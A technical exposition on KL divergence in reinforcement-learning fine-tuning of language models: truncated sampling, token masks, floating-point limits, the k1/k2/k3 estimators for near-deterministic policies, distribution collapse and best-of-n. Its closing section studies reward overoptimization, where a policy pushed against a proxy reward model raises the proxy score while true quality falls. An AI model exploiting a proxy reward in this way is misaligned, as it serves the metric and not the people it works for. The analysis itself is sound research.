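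Temperature can also affect which tokens truncation keeps. Minh and colleagues apply temperature before min-p, so min-p keeps a token if its logit is within τ log(1/m) of the highest. With $m = 0.1$, this margin is 2.3 at temperature 1 and 6.9 at temperature 3. In the rainbow example, "sunlight" has a probability of 1.3 percent at temperature 1, against 98.3 percent for "light", so min-p excludes it and its surprisal is infinite. At temperature 3, min-p keeps it, and its surprisal is 1.66 nats. Temperature can also change which tokens top-p and epsilon sampling keep, but not which tokens top-k keeps, because it doesn't change the order of the logits.

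### Which reference the training code uses

Training code can score outputs with a different distribution from the one the sampler used. The example code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* scores both the policy and the reference with the full softmax, which gives every output a finite surprisal even if the sampler truncated the policy.

According to NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, when a user turns on top-p or top-k, the training library applies the same filter to the policy's probabilities in the part of the loss that rewards good outputs. The reason, according to NVIDIA's code reference for *nemo_rl.algorithms.logits_sampling_utils*, is to keep training consistent with generation. The KL term uses unfiltered probabilities for both the policy and the reference. This avoids infinite KL values, but the outputs still come from the filtered policy, so the KL term describes a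 slightly different policy from the one that produced them.

The mismatch matters for policies that are close to deterministic. Suppose a policy gives its favored token a probability of 0.96 at every step and the sampler uses top-p at 0.95. The sampler keeps only that token, which makes the sampled policy exactly deterministic, something a softmax alone cannot do. Its KL is the surprisal of the output under the reference. Code that subtracts unfiltered log-probabilities underestimates this KL by 0.04 nats per token, or about 41 nats over 1,000 tokens.

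The recorded KL can even be negative, which a true KL never is. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for the TRL library warns that this can happen with top-k sampling. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the policy gives each of them 0.05 and spreads the rest thinly over the vocabulary. With $k = 2$, the sampler still always picks one of these two tokens. The average unfiltered log-ratio is −2.2 nats, while the KL of the truncated policy from the full reference is 0.11 nats. Because training subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, it rewards the policy for flattening its distribution, which Hugging Face notes can be easier to learn than the task itself. Its recommended settings turn off top-k and top-p during training.

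DeepSeek uses truncated sampling in training. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), top-p and top-k keep extremely unlikely tokens out of the training samples, but they give the sampling policy a different set of possible tokens from the policy being trained. This invalidates importance sampling, which reweights samples to correct for the gap between the two policies. DeepSeek therefore stores the mask of allowed tokens at each sampling step and applies it to the policy being trained. Combining this method with top-p helped keep the model's language consistent.

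The description of these masks leaves open whether they also apply to the reference. The KL is finite either way, since every sampled token is in the sampling policy's mask and has a positive probability under the reference, but the two choices give very different values for a collapsed policy. Once the policy gives its favored token a probability of at least 0.95 at every step, top-p at 0.95 keeps only that token. If only the policy is masked, the KL is the output's full surprisal under the reference. For a typical 100-token story, that is about 85 nats when the reference is a fine-tuned model and about 140 when it is a base model. If the reference gets the same mask, it also gives that token a probability of 1, and the KL is zero no matter how strange the output is.

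An earlier method, from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), restricts the policy to the top-p tokens of a periodically updated copy of itself. The mask therefore shifts as the policy moves away from the reference, so it doesn't confine the policy to tokens that are likely under the reference.

The KL can be infinite only if the reference itself is masked. A KL penalty based on such a reference would effectively ban every output that the mask excludes.

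### Masked tokens, grammars and vocabularies

Programs also remove tokens for reasons other than low probability. A minimum-length setting blocks the end-of-sequence token until the output is long enough. If the reference has this setting and the policy doesn't, a policy that ever stops too early has infinite KL. If the sampler uses the setting but the code scores full softmax distributions, the recorded KL can again be negative. A policy that puts 0.99 on the blocked end-of-sequence token has only 0.01 left for the tokens it produces, so their log-probabilities are low. Hugging Face lists minimum length as a second cause of negative KL.

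Grammar constraints work in the same way. The program blocks every token that would make the code or data format invalid. Suppose the only valid answers are "true" and "false". An unconstrained reference might give each a probability of 0.001, because it usually starts with a polite sentence. A policy that always answers "true" has a KL of 6.9 nats from this reference. If the reference has to follow the grammar too, each answer has a probability of one half, and the KL is 0.69 nats. A policy that gives the polite sentence any probability has an infinite KL from the constrained reference.

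The KL is also infinite if the policy uses a token missing from the reference's vocabulary. Developers sometimes add tokens to a model, for example to mark tool calls. If they have already frozen the reference, it has no logit for the new token and effectively gives it zero probability. Adding the token to both models makes the KL finite, but the reference's surprisal for it then depends on an untrained output vector. If the two models use entirely different tokenizers, their token sequences can't be compared, and the KL has to be calculated between distributions over text.

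NVIDIA describes a related failure with some models based on Qwen. As the policy drifts from its starting point, it can produce token number 151708, which isn't in the vocabulary, so generation stops with an error. This probably happens because the network's output layer has more rows than the tokenizer has tokens, a common result of padding. NVIDIA recommends setting top-p to 0.9999, which removes such a token as long as the policy gives it very little probability. The effect on KL is negligible, at most 0.1 nats per 1,000 tokens.

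### Outputs that never end

A policy that always produces an endless output has an infinite KL from a softmax reference with a token floor, because each of its infinitely many tokens adds at least a fixed positive amount. The KL may grow very slowly. In a repetitive loop, the reference can assign almost all its probability to each next token, and with Gemma 2's cap the smallest possible surprisal per token is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ nats.

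A truncated reference can assign positive probability to an endless output. Holtzman and colleagues found that the vast majority of phrases they tried become more probable each time they repeat. If the probability of every next token in a loop reaches 0.95, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only that token, and each further step has zero surprisal. A policy that enters the loop and never leaves then has a finite KL, equal to the total surprisal of the tokens before the loop becomes certain.

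The earlier policy with probabilities proportional to $1/k^2$ has infinite KL even though all its outputs end and the reference gives each of them positive probability. Random output lengths alone can cause this. Suppose a policy gives an output of $n$ tokens with probability proportional to $1/n^2$, always the same output for each length, and the reference's surprisal is 3 nats per token. The KL is then infinite, but about 61 percent of the outputs are a single token, and most samples would look harmless.

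The KL is infinite without a length limit, but it grows slowly as the limit increases. If the distribution of lengths is cut off at 1,000 tokens, the KL is 12.0 nats. At a million tokens it is 24.6 nats, and at a billion it is 37.2. Each thousandfold increase adds about 12.6 nats.

Two ordinary softmax models that give every token at least some minimum probability can't produce infinite KL, even without a length limit. If the policy gives the end-of-sequence token at least some probability η at every step, its average length is at most 1/η tokens. The reference's minimum probability limits the surprisal of each token, so the average surprisal of the whole output is finite. Infinite KL requires something that overrides the softmax, such as a mask that removes the end-of-sequence token or a program that sets the output length. Truncating only the policy can do this, because top-p removes the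 end-of-sequence token whenever it is unlikely enough.

In practice, training code limits output length and needs a rule for outputs that reach the limit. NVIDIA's library has an option, off by default, that removes these outputs from the loss. With this option on, a policy that never stops contributes nothing to the training update, not even through the KL penalty.

### The reverse direction

The reverse divergence KL(π_ref‖δ_y) is infinite whenever the reference can produce any output other than $y$. This follows from the support condition, because the divergence averages over the reference's outputs and the policy gives every output except $y$ zero probability.

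For nearly deterministic policies, the KL divergences in both directions can be finite but very different. The earlier policy gives an output with a surprisal of 50 nats 99 percent of the time and otherwise samples from the reference. Its KL from the reference is 49.4 nats. The reverse divergence is only 4.6 nats, because the policy still gives the reference's ordinary outputs a hundredth of their usual probability. As the policy samples from the reference less often, the first value approaches 50 nats and the second grows without bound, but only as the logarithm of one over that frequency. The second value is 13.8 nats when the policy samples from the reference one time in a million.

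Best-of-n sampling shows a similar contrast. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives bounds of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL from the reference and $n - 1 - \log n$ for the reverse. At $n = 1{,}000$ these are 5.9 and 992 nats. In the earlier example with two equally likely outputs, the KL from the reference never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the reverse divergence is 2.8 nats at $n = 10$ and 34 nats at $n = 100$. The reverse divergence keeps growing because each extra draw halves the probability that best-of-n returns the worse output, while the reference still gives that output half the time.

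Language models also learn from text by minimizing KL divergence in the reverse direction, with the training data in place of the reference. A model that put all its probability on a single output would have infinite loss on any other text.

### Infinities caused by rounding

A computed KL can be infinite even when the true value is finite. A probability too small for the computer's number format becomes zero, so code that computes the softmax and then takes its logarithm gets minus infinity.

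| Number format | Smallest positive number | Its surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.6 |
| bfloat16 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 92.2 |
| float32 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 103.3 |
| float64 | 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴ | 744.4 |

With float16, the limit of about 17 nats is low enough to affect real tokens. Jamba's start-of-text marker, with a probability of about 10⁻⁸, would get an infinite surprisal instead of 18.4 nats. With float32, a single token rarely causes trouble, since Gemma 2's bound is 72.5 nats. But some hardware settings treat the very smallest numbers as zero, which lowers the float32 limit to 87.3 nats. Gemma 2's bound exceeds that limit at a temperature of 0.7, where it is 98.2 nats.

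Multiplying token probabilities causes the same problem much sooner. A typical 100-token story from a base model has a surprisal of about 140 nats, so its probability is too small for float32. At 0.94 nats per token, the figure for the mathematics dataset, a 1,000-token output has a probability too small even for float64.

A log-softmax avoids this by never storing the probability. It subtracts the largest logit before it takes any exponentials:

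$$\log \pi(v) = z_v - z_{\max} - \log \sum_u e^{z_u - z_{\max}}.$$

Log-softmax subtracts the largest logit from every logit, so the sum of exponentials includes $e^0 = 1$. The sum is therefore at least 1, and its logarithm can't be minus infinity. If two tokens have logits of 0 and −200, softmax in float32 rounds the second token's probability to zero, and the logarithm of that is minus infinity. Log-softmax gives −200 − 0 − log 1 = −200, which is correct to within rounding. Summing these log-probabilities over the tokens gives a finite total even for long outputs.

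If the surprisal is still infinite with a log-softmax and the network produced finite logits, the usual cause is a mask that set a logit to minus infinity. Some programs use a large negative number such as −10⁹ instead, which gives a forbidden token a surprisal of about a billion nats. That value comes from the programmer's choice of number and doesn't measure anything about the reference.

Masks can also make the KL calculation return "not a number" (NaN). The definition of KL counts a term as zero when the policy's probability is zero, but standard computer arithmetic returns NaN for zero times infinity. Code that sums over the whole vocabulary therefore has to skip tokens that have zero probability under the policy.

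## How sampled KL estimates behave when the policy is deterministic

Training code usually estimates the KL from sampled outputs, because the exact value is a sum over all possible outputs. With a deterministic policy, one widely used estimator can give 4.8 nats for a 1,000-token output whose true KL is 100 nats, even when every log-probability is finite and correct.

### Three estimators

Most code uses one of three formulas that Schulman compared in *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020). All three start from the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token,

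$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

and are defined as

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

The first, k1, is the log-ratio from the definition of KL, so its average over the policy's samples is the KL. Individual k1 values vary a lot and can be negative. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average generally differs from the KL. The third, k3, adds r − 1 to k1. This term normally averages zero and tends to be low when k1 is high, which cancels some of the variation in k1. Since log r never exceeds r − 1, k3 is never negative.

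Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. For a pair with a KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the KL, while those of k2 and k3 were 1.4 times the KL. The average of k2 was off by 0.2 percent. For a pair with a KL of 0.5, k2 was 25 percent too high on average, while k3 was still unbiased and varied slightly less than k1 or k2.

GRPO uses k3. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm, computes k3 for each token and calls it an unbiased estimator. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) says k3 is preferable to k1 because it has lower variance and can't be negative.

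### Values for a deterministic policy

A deterministic policy gives its chosen token a probability of 1, so r is the reference's probability for that token. If the token's surprisal is s, then r = e⁻ˢ and

$$k_1 = s, \qquad k_2 = \frac{s^2}{2}, \qquad k_3 = s - 1 + e^{-s}.$$

Only k1 equals the true KL at every surprisal.

| Surprisal, and k1 (nats) | Reference's probability | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
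| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.005 | 0.0048 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.5 | 0.368 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 50 | 9.00005 |

k2 is too low for surprisals below 2 nats and too high for larger ones. The error in k3 is 1 − e⁻ˢ, the total probability that the reference gives to the other tokens. The error never exceeds 1 nat per token, but it makes up most of the surprisal when the token is predictable.

Suppose a policy always gives the same 1,000-token output, and each token has a surprisal of 0.1 nats under the reference. The true KL is 100 nats, but summed over the tokens, k2 gives 5 and k3 gives 4.8. Drawing more outputs doesn't correct these estimates because every output is identical, and their zero variance makes them look precise.

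No fixed factor would correct these figures, because the error depends on how the surprisal is spread over the tokens. If ten tokens have 10 nats of surprisal each and the other 990 have almost none, the KL is still 100 nats, but k3 gives 90 and k2 gives 500. Applying the formulas once to the probability of the whole output gives 99 for k3 and 5,000 for k2.

Both formulas did well in Schulman's first test because the two distributions were close and overlapped everywhere. The log-ratio was positive for some samples and negative for others, so the values mostly cancelled, leaving about half the average squared log-ratio, which is k2. For a deterministic policy, the log-ratios are never negative, so nothing cancels, and the KL grows in proportion to s instead of s².

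### Why an unbiased estimator comes out too low

The claim that k3 is unbiased depends on r averaging 1 over the policy's samples. That average is

$$\sum_{v:\,\pi(v)>0} \pi(v)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi(v)} \;=\; \sum_{v:\,\pi(v)>0} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v),$$

which is the reference's total probability for tokens that the policy can produce. It equals 1 only if the policy's support covers the reference's. As Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, this is a different condition from the one for a finite KL, which requires the reference's support to cover the policy's. A deterministic policy compared with a softmax reference has a finite KL but fails the condition for k3. The average of r is then e⁻ˢ instead of 1, which accounts for the whole error.

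PyTorch's documentation for a k3 function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, also requires the tokens to be samples from the policy whose log-probabilities the code uses. This excludes prompt tokens and outputs decoded at temperature 0 but scored at temperature 1.

A trained softmax policy is never exactly deterministic, so k3 is in principle an unbiased estimator of its KL divergence. But it is unbiased only because very rare samples have very large values. Suppose the policy in the 1,000-token example instead strays from its favored token with a probability of one in 100 million at each step, choosing among the other tokens in the same proportions as the reference. The reference gives those tokens a combined probability of 0.095, so r and k3 are both about 9.5 million for a stray token.

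A batch of 1,024 outputs contains about a million tokens. For simplicity, we assume that a stray token doesn't affect the tokens after it. About 99 percent of batches contain no stray token, and in those k3 averages 4.8 nats per output. The remaining 1 percent contain a stray token, which raises the average to about 9,300 nats. The mean over many batches is 100 nats, the correct value, but hardly any single batch gives an estimate near it.

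In this example k3 also has a much higher variance than k1, with a standard deviation of about 950 nats per token against 0.0016, because a stray token has a k1 of only −16. The standard deviation of k3 keeps growing as stray tokens become rarer.

The closest published test is by Amini and colleagues. They trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, drew 4,000 outputs for each of 512 prompts, and estimated the KL from the original model. The average estimate was 6.76 nats with k1 and 6.28 with k3 applied to whole outputs. The standard deviation of estimates based on one sample per prompt was 0.16 for k1 and 2.54 for k3. k3's variance came from occasional negative reviews, which the original model wrote far more often than the trained one.

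They attribute the low average to numerical instability, but missing samples could also explain it. For whole outputs, k3 falls short by the share of the reference's probability that the sample misses, so a gap of 0.48 nats would fit a sample that misses about half of it. The trained model still wrote varied reviews, so this did not test a nearly deterministic policy.

### Token averages and sequence sums

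Many training programs report the KL estimate as an average over tokens instead of a sum. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, divides each output's total by its length. In the 1,000-token example, the reported figure is then 0.0048 nats, about 1/20,000 of the KL of the whole output. Someone reading the training log could wrongly conclude that the policy has hardly changed.

A per-token average also hides differences in length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token output has a KL of 10 nats and a 10,000-token output has a KL of 1,000. The average can even fall while the total KL rises. Suppose a policy always gives a 100-token output at 0.5 nats per token, or 50 nats in total, and is then trained to add 900 predictable tokens at 0.01 nats each. The KL rises to 59 nats, but the average drops from 0.5 to 0.059.

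Programs also average the estimates in different ways. *KDRL* (2025), a method that combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model, adds up the estimates for all outputs to a question and divides by their combined length. If one output has 100 tokens at 1 nat each and another has 900 tokens at 0.1 nats each, GRPO's method gives 0.55, the mean of the two outputs' per-token averages, while KDRL's gives 0.19. Multiplying 0.19 by the mean length of 500 tokens gives 95 nats, the correct mean per output. Multiplying 0.55 by 500 gives 275, so GRPO-style averages can't be converted to whole-output KL without the length of each output.

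### Gradients and training experiments

Training depends on the gradient of the KL penalty, and an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages zero, because the software holds the sampled tokens fixed and so misses how the weights affect which tokens the policy samples. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient for a single choice, although k2 itself is biased. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π).

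When the policy is nearly deterministic, the gradient of the true KL with respect to the logits is close to zero, however large the KL is, because small changes in the logits hardly change the probabilities. The gradient of the reverse divergence doesn't shrink this way, and in the example with stray tokens it pushes the favored token's logit down with a strength of about 0.095 at each step. But a program that differentiates k3 gets almost all of that push from the stray tokens, which 99 percent of batches don't contain.

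The alternative to differentiating the estimate is to subtract it from the reward. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both roles by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems:

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Differentiated in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable, best test results | Often unstable |
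| k3 | Partial or complete collapse | Stable, weaker test results |

With Qwen and a penalty coefficient of 0.05, subtracting k1 from the reward worked better than differentiating k3. The average relative improvement was 6 percent on mathematics tests and 19 percent on science tests outside the training subject.

Shah and colleagues suggest that high bias and variance caused the collapse when they subtracted k3 from the reward. This could happen through stray tokens. In the example above, a stray token has a k1 of −16, so subtracting k1 rewards the policy for returning to text that is more likely under the reference. The same token has a k3 of 9.5 million, so subtracting k3 heavily penalizes that move and makes the policy more deterministic. The experiments didn't isolate this effect.

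*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies the estimators to whole outputs of diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. Only k2 gave stable and effective training. Shah and colleagues left k2 out, so the two studies don't conflict on it.

Some programs also limit the log-ratio before they compute k3, to avoid overflow. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) warns that the gradient is zero outside the limits, so the penalty no longer pulls back tokens that drift past them. It reports that such tokens are a dominant sign of coming collapse, and replaces the hard limit with a linear extension of the formula. The limit can also lower the reported KL. If a program keeps the log-ratio between −5 and 5, a deterministic policy's token with a surprisal of 10 nats has a k3 of 4.0 instead of 9.0.

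*Dropout-GRPO* inverts the ratio, with the policy's probability in the numerator. For a deterministic policy, its formula gives eˢ − s − 1, which is about 22,000 when s is 10 nats, or about 880 with the straight-line extension. Two programs that both label their estimate k3 can therefore report very different numbers for the same policy.

None of these studies appears to test a deterministic or nearly deterministic policy whose KL is known. This section's values for such policies come from the formulas, and how often such values distort real training runs is unknown.

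### Computing KL over the full vocabulary

Instead of relying on the sampled token, a program can use the chain rule to compute the next-token KL exactly at each position in an output and add up the results. Every token then counts in proportion to its probability, whether or not the program sampled it. In the example with stray tokens, each position adds 0.1 nats and the total is 100 nats in every batch. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, never negative and never more variable than k1. In their film-review experiment, it lowered the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11.

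Lambert also includes this version in his example code, using PyTorch's KL function. The function's "batchmean" setting divides by the number of outputs rather than the number of tokens, so it gives a sum over positions.

The full-vocabulary sum still uses sampled prefixes. Suppose one output in 1,000 lapses into a fixed string with a surprisal of 12,000 nats. This adds about 12 nats to the KL, but a sample of 64 outputs has only a 6 percent chance of including a lapse. If no sampled output contains the lapse, the sum still includes its first token but not the tokens that follow.

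Computing the KL over the full vocabulary takes little extra time, since the models calculate all the logits anyway, but it needs more memory. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the log-probabilities for one 1,000-token output take up about 513 megabytes per model in float32. Zhang and Ba (2026) reduce this in *EMA Policy Gradient* by computing the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens and sampling one of the rest, weighted by the combined probability of all the tokens outside the top k. For a nearly deterministic policy, k = 1 is enough because the favored token accounts for almost the entire KL and the weight on the sampled token is tiny.

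Zhang and Ba combined this estimator with a reference that slowly follows the policy during training. With both changes, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 53.9 percent on a set of olympiad problems, against 50.8 percent with ordinary GRPO, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Because the reference moves, the KL in their penalty doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the original model.

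If the policy is exactly deterministic, summing k1 over the whole output gives the KL. This requires only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens, not a sum over the full vocabulary.

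## Where reward optimization ends and what that does to overoptimization curves

A policy's KL at the end of reward training depends on which outputs score highest and how probable they are under the reference. Maximizing reward without a penalty, weakening a KL penalty toward zero, and raising n in best-of-n sampling all lead to the top-scoring outputs. But when several outputs tie for the top score, their final KLs can differ by hundreds of nats.

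### Reward without a penalty

A policy's expected reward is the average of its outputs' rewards, weighted by their probabilities, so moving probability from a lower-scoring output to a higher-scoring one always raises it. If a single output scores highest, the optimal policy always gives that output, and its KL divergence from the reference is the output's surprisal under the reference.

Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from errors in the reward. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible output, the optimal policy would still give only the best one, so it would answer a given request for a poem with the same poem every time.

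If several outputs tie for the highest score, any way of dividing the probability among them is optimal. Call the set of tied outputs $S$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}^S$ be the reference restricted to $S$, with its probabilities rescaled to total 1. For any policy that gives only outputs in $S$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(S) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^S).$$

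The first term is the minimum KL for a policy that only produces outputs in $S$, and the second measures how much the policy's distribution within $S$ differs from the reference's. Maximizing reward without a KL penalty determines only the first term, so the final KL can be anywhere between $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(S)$ and the surprisal, under the reference, of the least likely output in $S$.

### A KL penalty that shrinks to zero

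With a penalty coefficient β, the optimal policy is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ rescales the probabilities to total 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior and the exponential as the evidence.

The formula is the exponential reweighting that Shin and colleagues used, with 1/β in place of α. As β approaches 0, the distribution therefore approaches the reference restricted to $S$, which has a KL of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(S)$. If the reward is pass or fail, sampling the reference until an output passes gives this same limiting distribution.

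Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) prove a closely related result in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. They show that coverage, the sum of $\pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all outputs, rises to $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(S)$ as the penalty vanishes. The limiting KL is the log of that value.

Suppose 10 percent of the reference's outputs are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other.

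| β | Correct outputs | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.2% | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.408 |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 1.958 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.298 |
| Toward 0 | 100% | 2.303 |

The change is much more abrupt when correct outputs are rare. If the only correct output has a surprisal of 200 nats, the optimal policy produces it with probability 0.005 percent at β = 1/190 and 99.995 percent at β = 1/210, and the KL rises from 0.01 to 200 nats. Training would not follow this path, because it would almost never sample the correct output.

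Learned reward models give real-valued scores, so exact ties are rare, but a small difference in score has little effect until β is very small. Suppose the best output scores 1.00 with a surprisal of 100 nats, and another scores 0.99 with a surprisal of 50 nats. The best output becomes the more probable of the two only when 0.01/β exceeds 50, or when β is below 0.0002.

Training for longer can have the same effect as weakening the penalty. An idealized training step multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and rescales. After $k$ of these steps, the policy equals the penalized optimum for β = 1/(ηk), even though no step included a penalty. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward depended on the KL and not on the penalty coefficient, so a penalty acted like stopping early. They warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings. Real neural network updates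 also follow the idealized step only roughly.

### Best-of-n as n grows

If the top-scoring output has probability ε under the reference, best-of-n returns it with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If several outputs tie for the top score and the program picks at random among the tied candidates, it returns each output in $S$ in proportion to its reference probability. Best-of-n therefore has the same limit as optimization with a vanishing KL penalty.

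In the example with two equally likely outputs, the KL stops at log 2, while the usual formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, keeps growing as $n$ grows. Beirami and colleagues also prove an upper bound that depends on ε. The table shows this bound for a top output with probability 0.001.

| n | Usual formula (nats) | Bound for ε = 0.001 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 5.88 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 6.91 |
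| 60,000 | 10.00 | 6.91 |

The bound levels off at log(1/ε), the surprisal of the top output. The usual formula starts to fail once n is large enough for the draws to include the top output.

They also show when the formula is accurate. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. At n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats if every output has a surprisal of at least 25 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short ones may not. One prompt in that experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the best of ten samples was "A sponge". If a reward model ranked such an answer first and the reference produced it one percent of the time, the KL of best-of-n would never exceed 4.6 nats.

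For long outputs, best-of-n practically never gets near its limit. If the top output is a story with a surprisal of 85 nats, finding it would take about 10³⁷ draws.

Aminian and colleagues study a softer version of best-of-n, which draws the final answer from the n candidates with probabilities that rise with the score. As n grows, this approaches the penalized optimum instead of collapsing onto the top score. They tested it with a one-billion-parameter model and two reward models, and used another language model to judge true quality. With the weaker reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and the softer version reduced this decline.

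### Many correct outputs, one collapsed policy

Ties in reward are common when a program checks the answers, since every correct solution earns the same reward. If 10 percent of the reference's outputs are correct, a policy can always answer correctly at a KL of 2.3 nats by sampling the correct outputs in the same proportions as the reference. If it collapses onto one correct 1,000-token solution with an average surprisal of 0.207 nats per token under the reference, its KL is 207 nats. About 205 of those nats come from lost variety and don't increase the reward.

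Any positive KL penalty makes the optimal policy keep this variety. Without a penalty, the varied policy and the collapsed one earn the same reward, so chance can determine which one training produces. When a batch contains one correct solution more often than another, training may reinforce it more, which makes it more likely to appear in the next batch, and nothing in the reward reverses this drift.

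A KL of 200 nats therefore doesn't show that correct answers were rare under the reference.

The minimum KL also varies between prompts. If the reference answers three questions correctly 50, 10 and 0.1 percent of the time, the minimum KLs are 0.69, 2.30 and 6.91 nats, for an average of 3.30. Using the average accuracy of 20 percent instead would give 1.61 nats, less than half the true average.

### How close trained policies come to determinism

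Korbak and colleagues cite reports of collapse in translation, summarization, story generation, video captioning, dialogue and code generation. The policies became less fluent and less diverse, as measured by perplexity, entropy and repetition. This shows that they moved toward determinism, but not that they reached it.

Researchers who train reasoning models use the term entropy collapse for a steep fall in next-token entropy during reinforcement learning. A policy with low next-token entropy can still produce many different outputs. At 0.01 nats per token, the distribution over 1,000-token outputs has an entropy of 10 nats, the same as an even choice among about 22,000 outputs. For one 1,000-token output to make up half of a policy's samples, the policy must have only about a 0.0007 probability of departing from it at each token.

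Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary preference training stays far from this point. After DPO or PPO, their story-writing models still had 0.77 nats of entropy per token. Over 100 tokens, that is comparable to choosing evenly among about 10³³ stories. Their two reasoning models, at 0.207 nats per token, were also far from deterministic. These models come from particular training recipes, and longer reinforcement learning without a penalty could reduce entropy much further.

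Ziegler and colleagues set a KL target of 8 nats, and Amini and colleagues measured a KL of 6.8 nats. Both values are also small compared with the surprisal of typical long outputs.

### The curves fitted in 2022

The scaling curves that Gao and colleagues published in 2022 are still the starting point for work on overoptimization, although the models are now old. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and 10 percent of these served as a test set. Scores were normalized so that the initial policy averages 0 and gold scores have a variance of 1.

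The horizontal axis is $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, so 4 nats is at 2 and 100 nats at 10. The fitted gold reward is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

with coefficients $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. (The original uses α and β, but β here is not the penalty coefficient.) Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, which means that gold reward fell off more slowly.

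Both curves rise, peak and then fall without limit. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to the initial policy's score at twice that distance, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to the initial score at $e$ times that distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. These ratios are the same for any positive $a$ and $b$.

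Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. On the $d$ axis, this extended the range by only about 30 percent, from 2.4 to 3.2. They also checked that both forms extrapolated from lower to higher KLs within their data.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", the KL in reinforcement learning without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while in best-of-n it grows with log n. Both kinds of growth must stop at the ceiling, which no policy's KL can exceed. The proxy score, which grew roughly in proportion to $d$ (the square root of the KL) at higher KLs, must also level off once the policy gives only top-scoring outputs.

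### Why the fitted curves must fail

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes outputs outside the range of text on which the proxy learned to predict the gold score. They write that the term with $b$ "results in an unbounded loss of utility" in the limit of optimization.

The fitted curves go to minus infinity as $d$ grows, but the gold reward in the experiments can't if output length is limited. There are then finitely many outputs, and the gold model gives each a finite score. A policy's gold reward is an average of these scores, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The fitted curves must therefore fail somewhere.

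The earlier reference gives outputs A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05. If the proxy scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their gold scores are 0, 1, 2 and −1, then the proxy is right about every output except D, the rarest.

| β | KL (nats) | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.29 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.82 | 0.72 |
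| 0.5 | 1.53 | 2.52 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 2.64 | 2.93 | −0.79 |
| Toward 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

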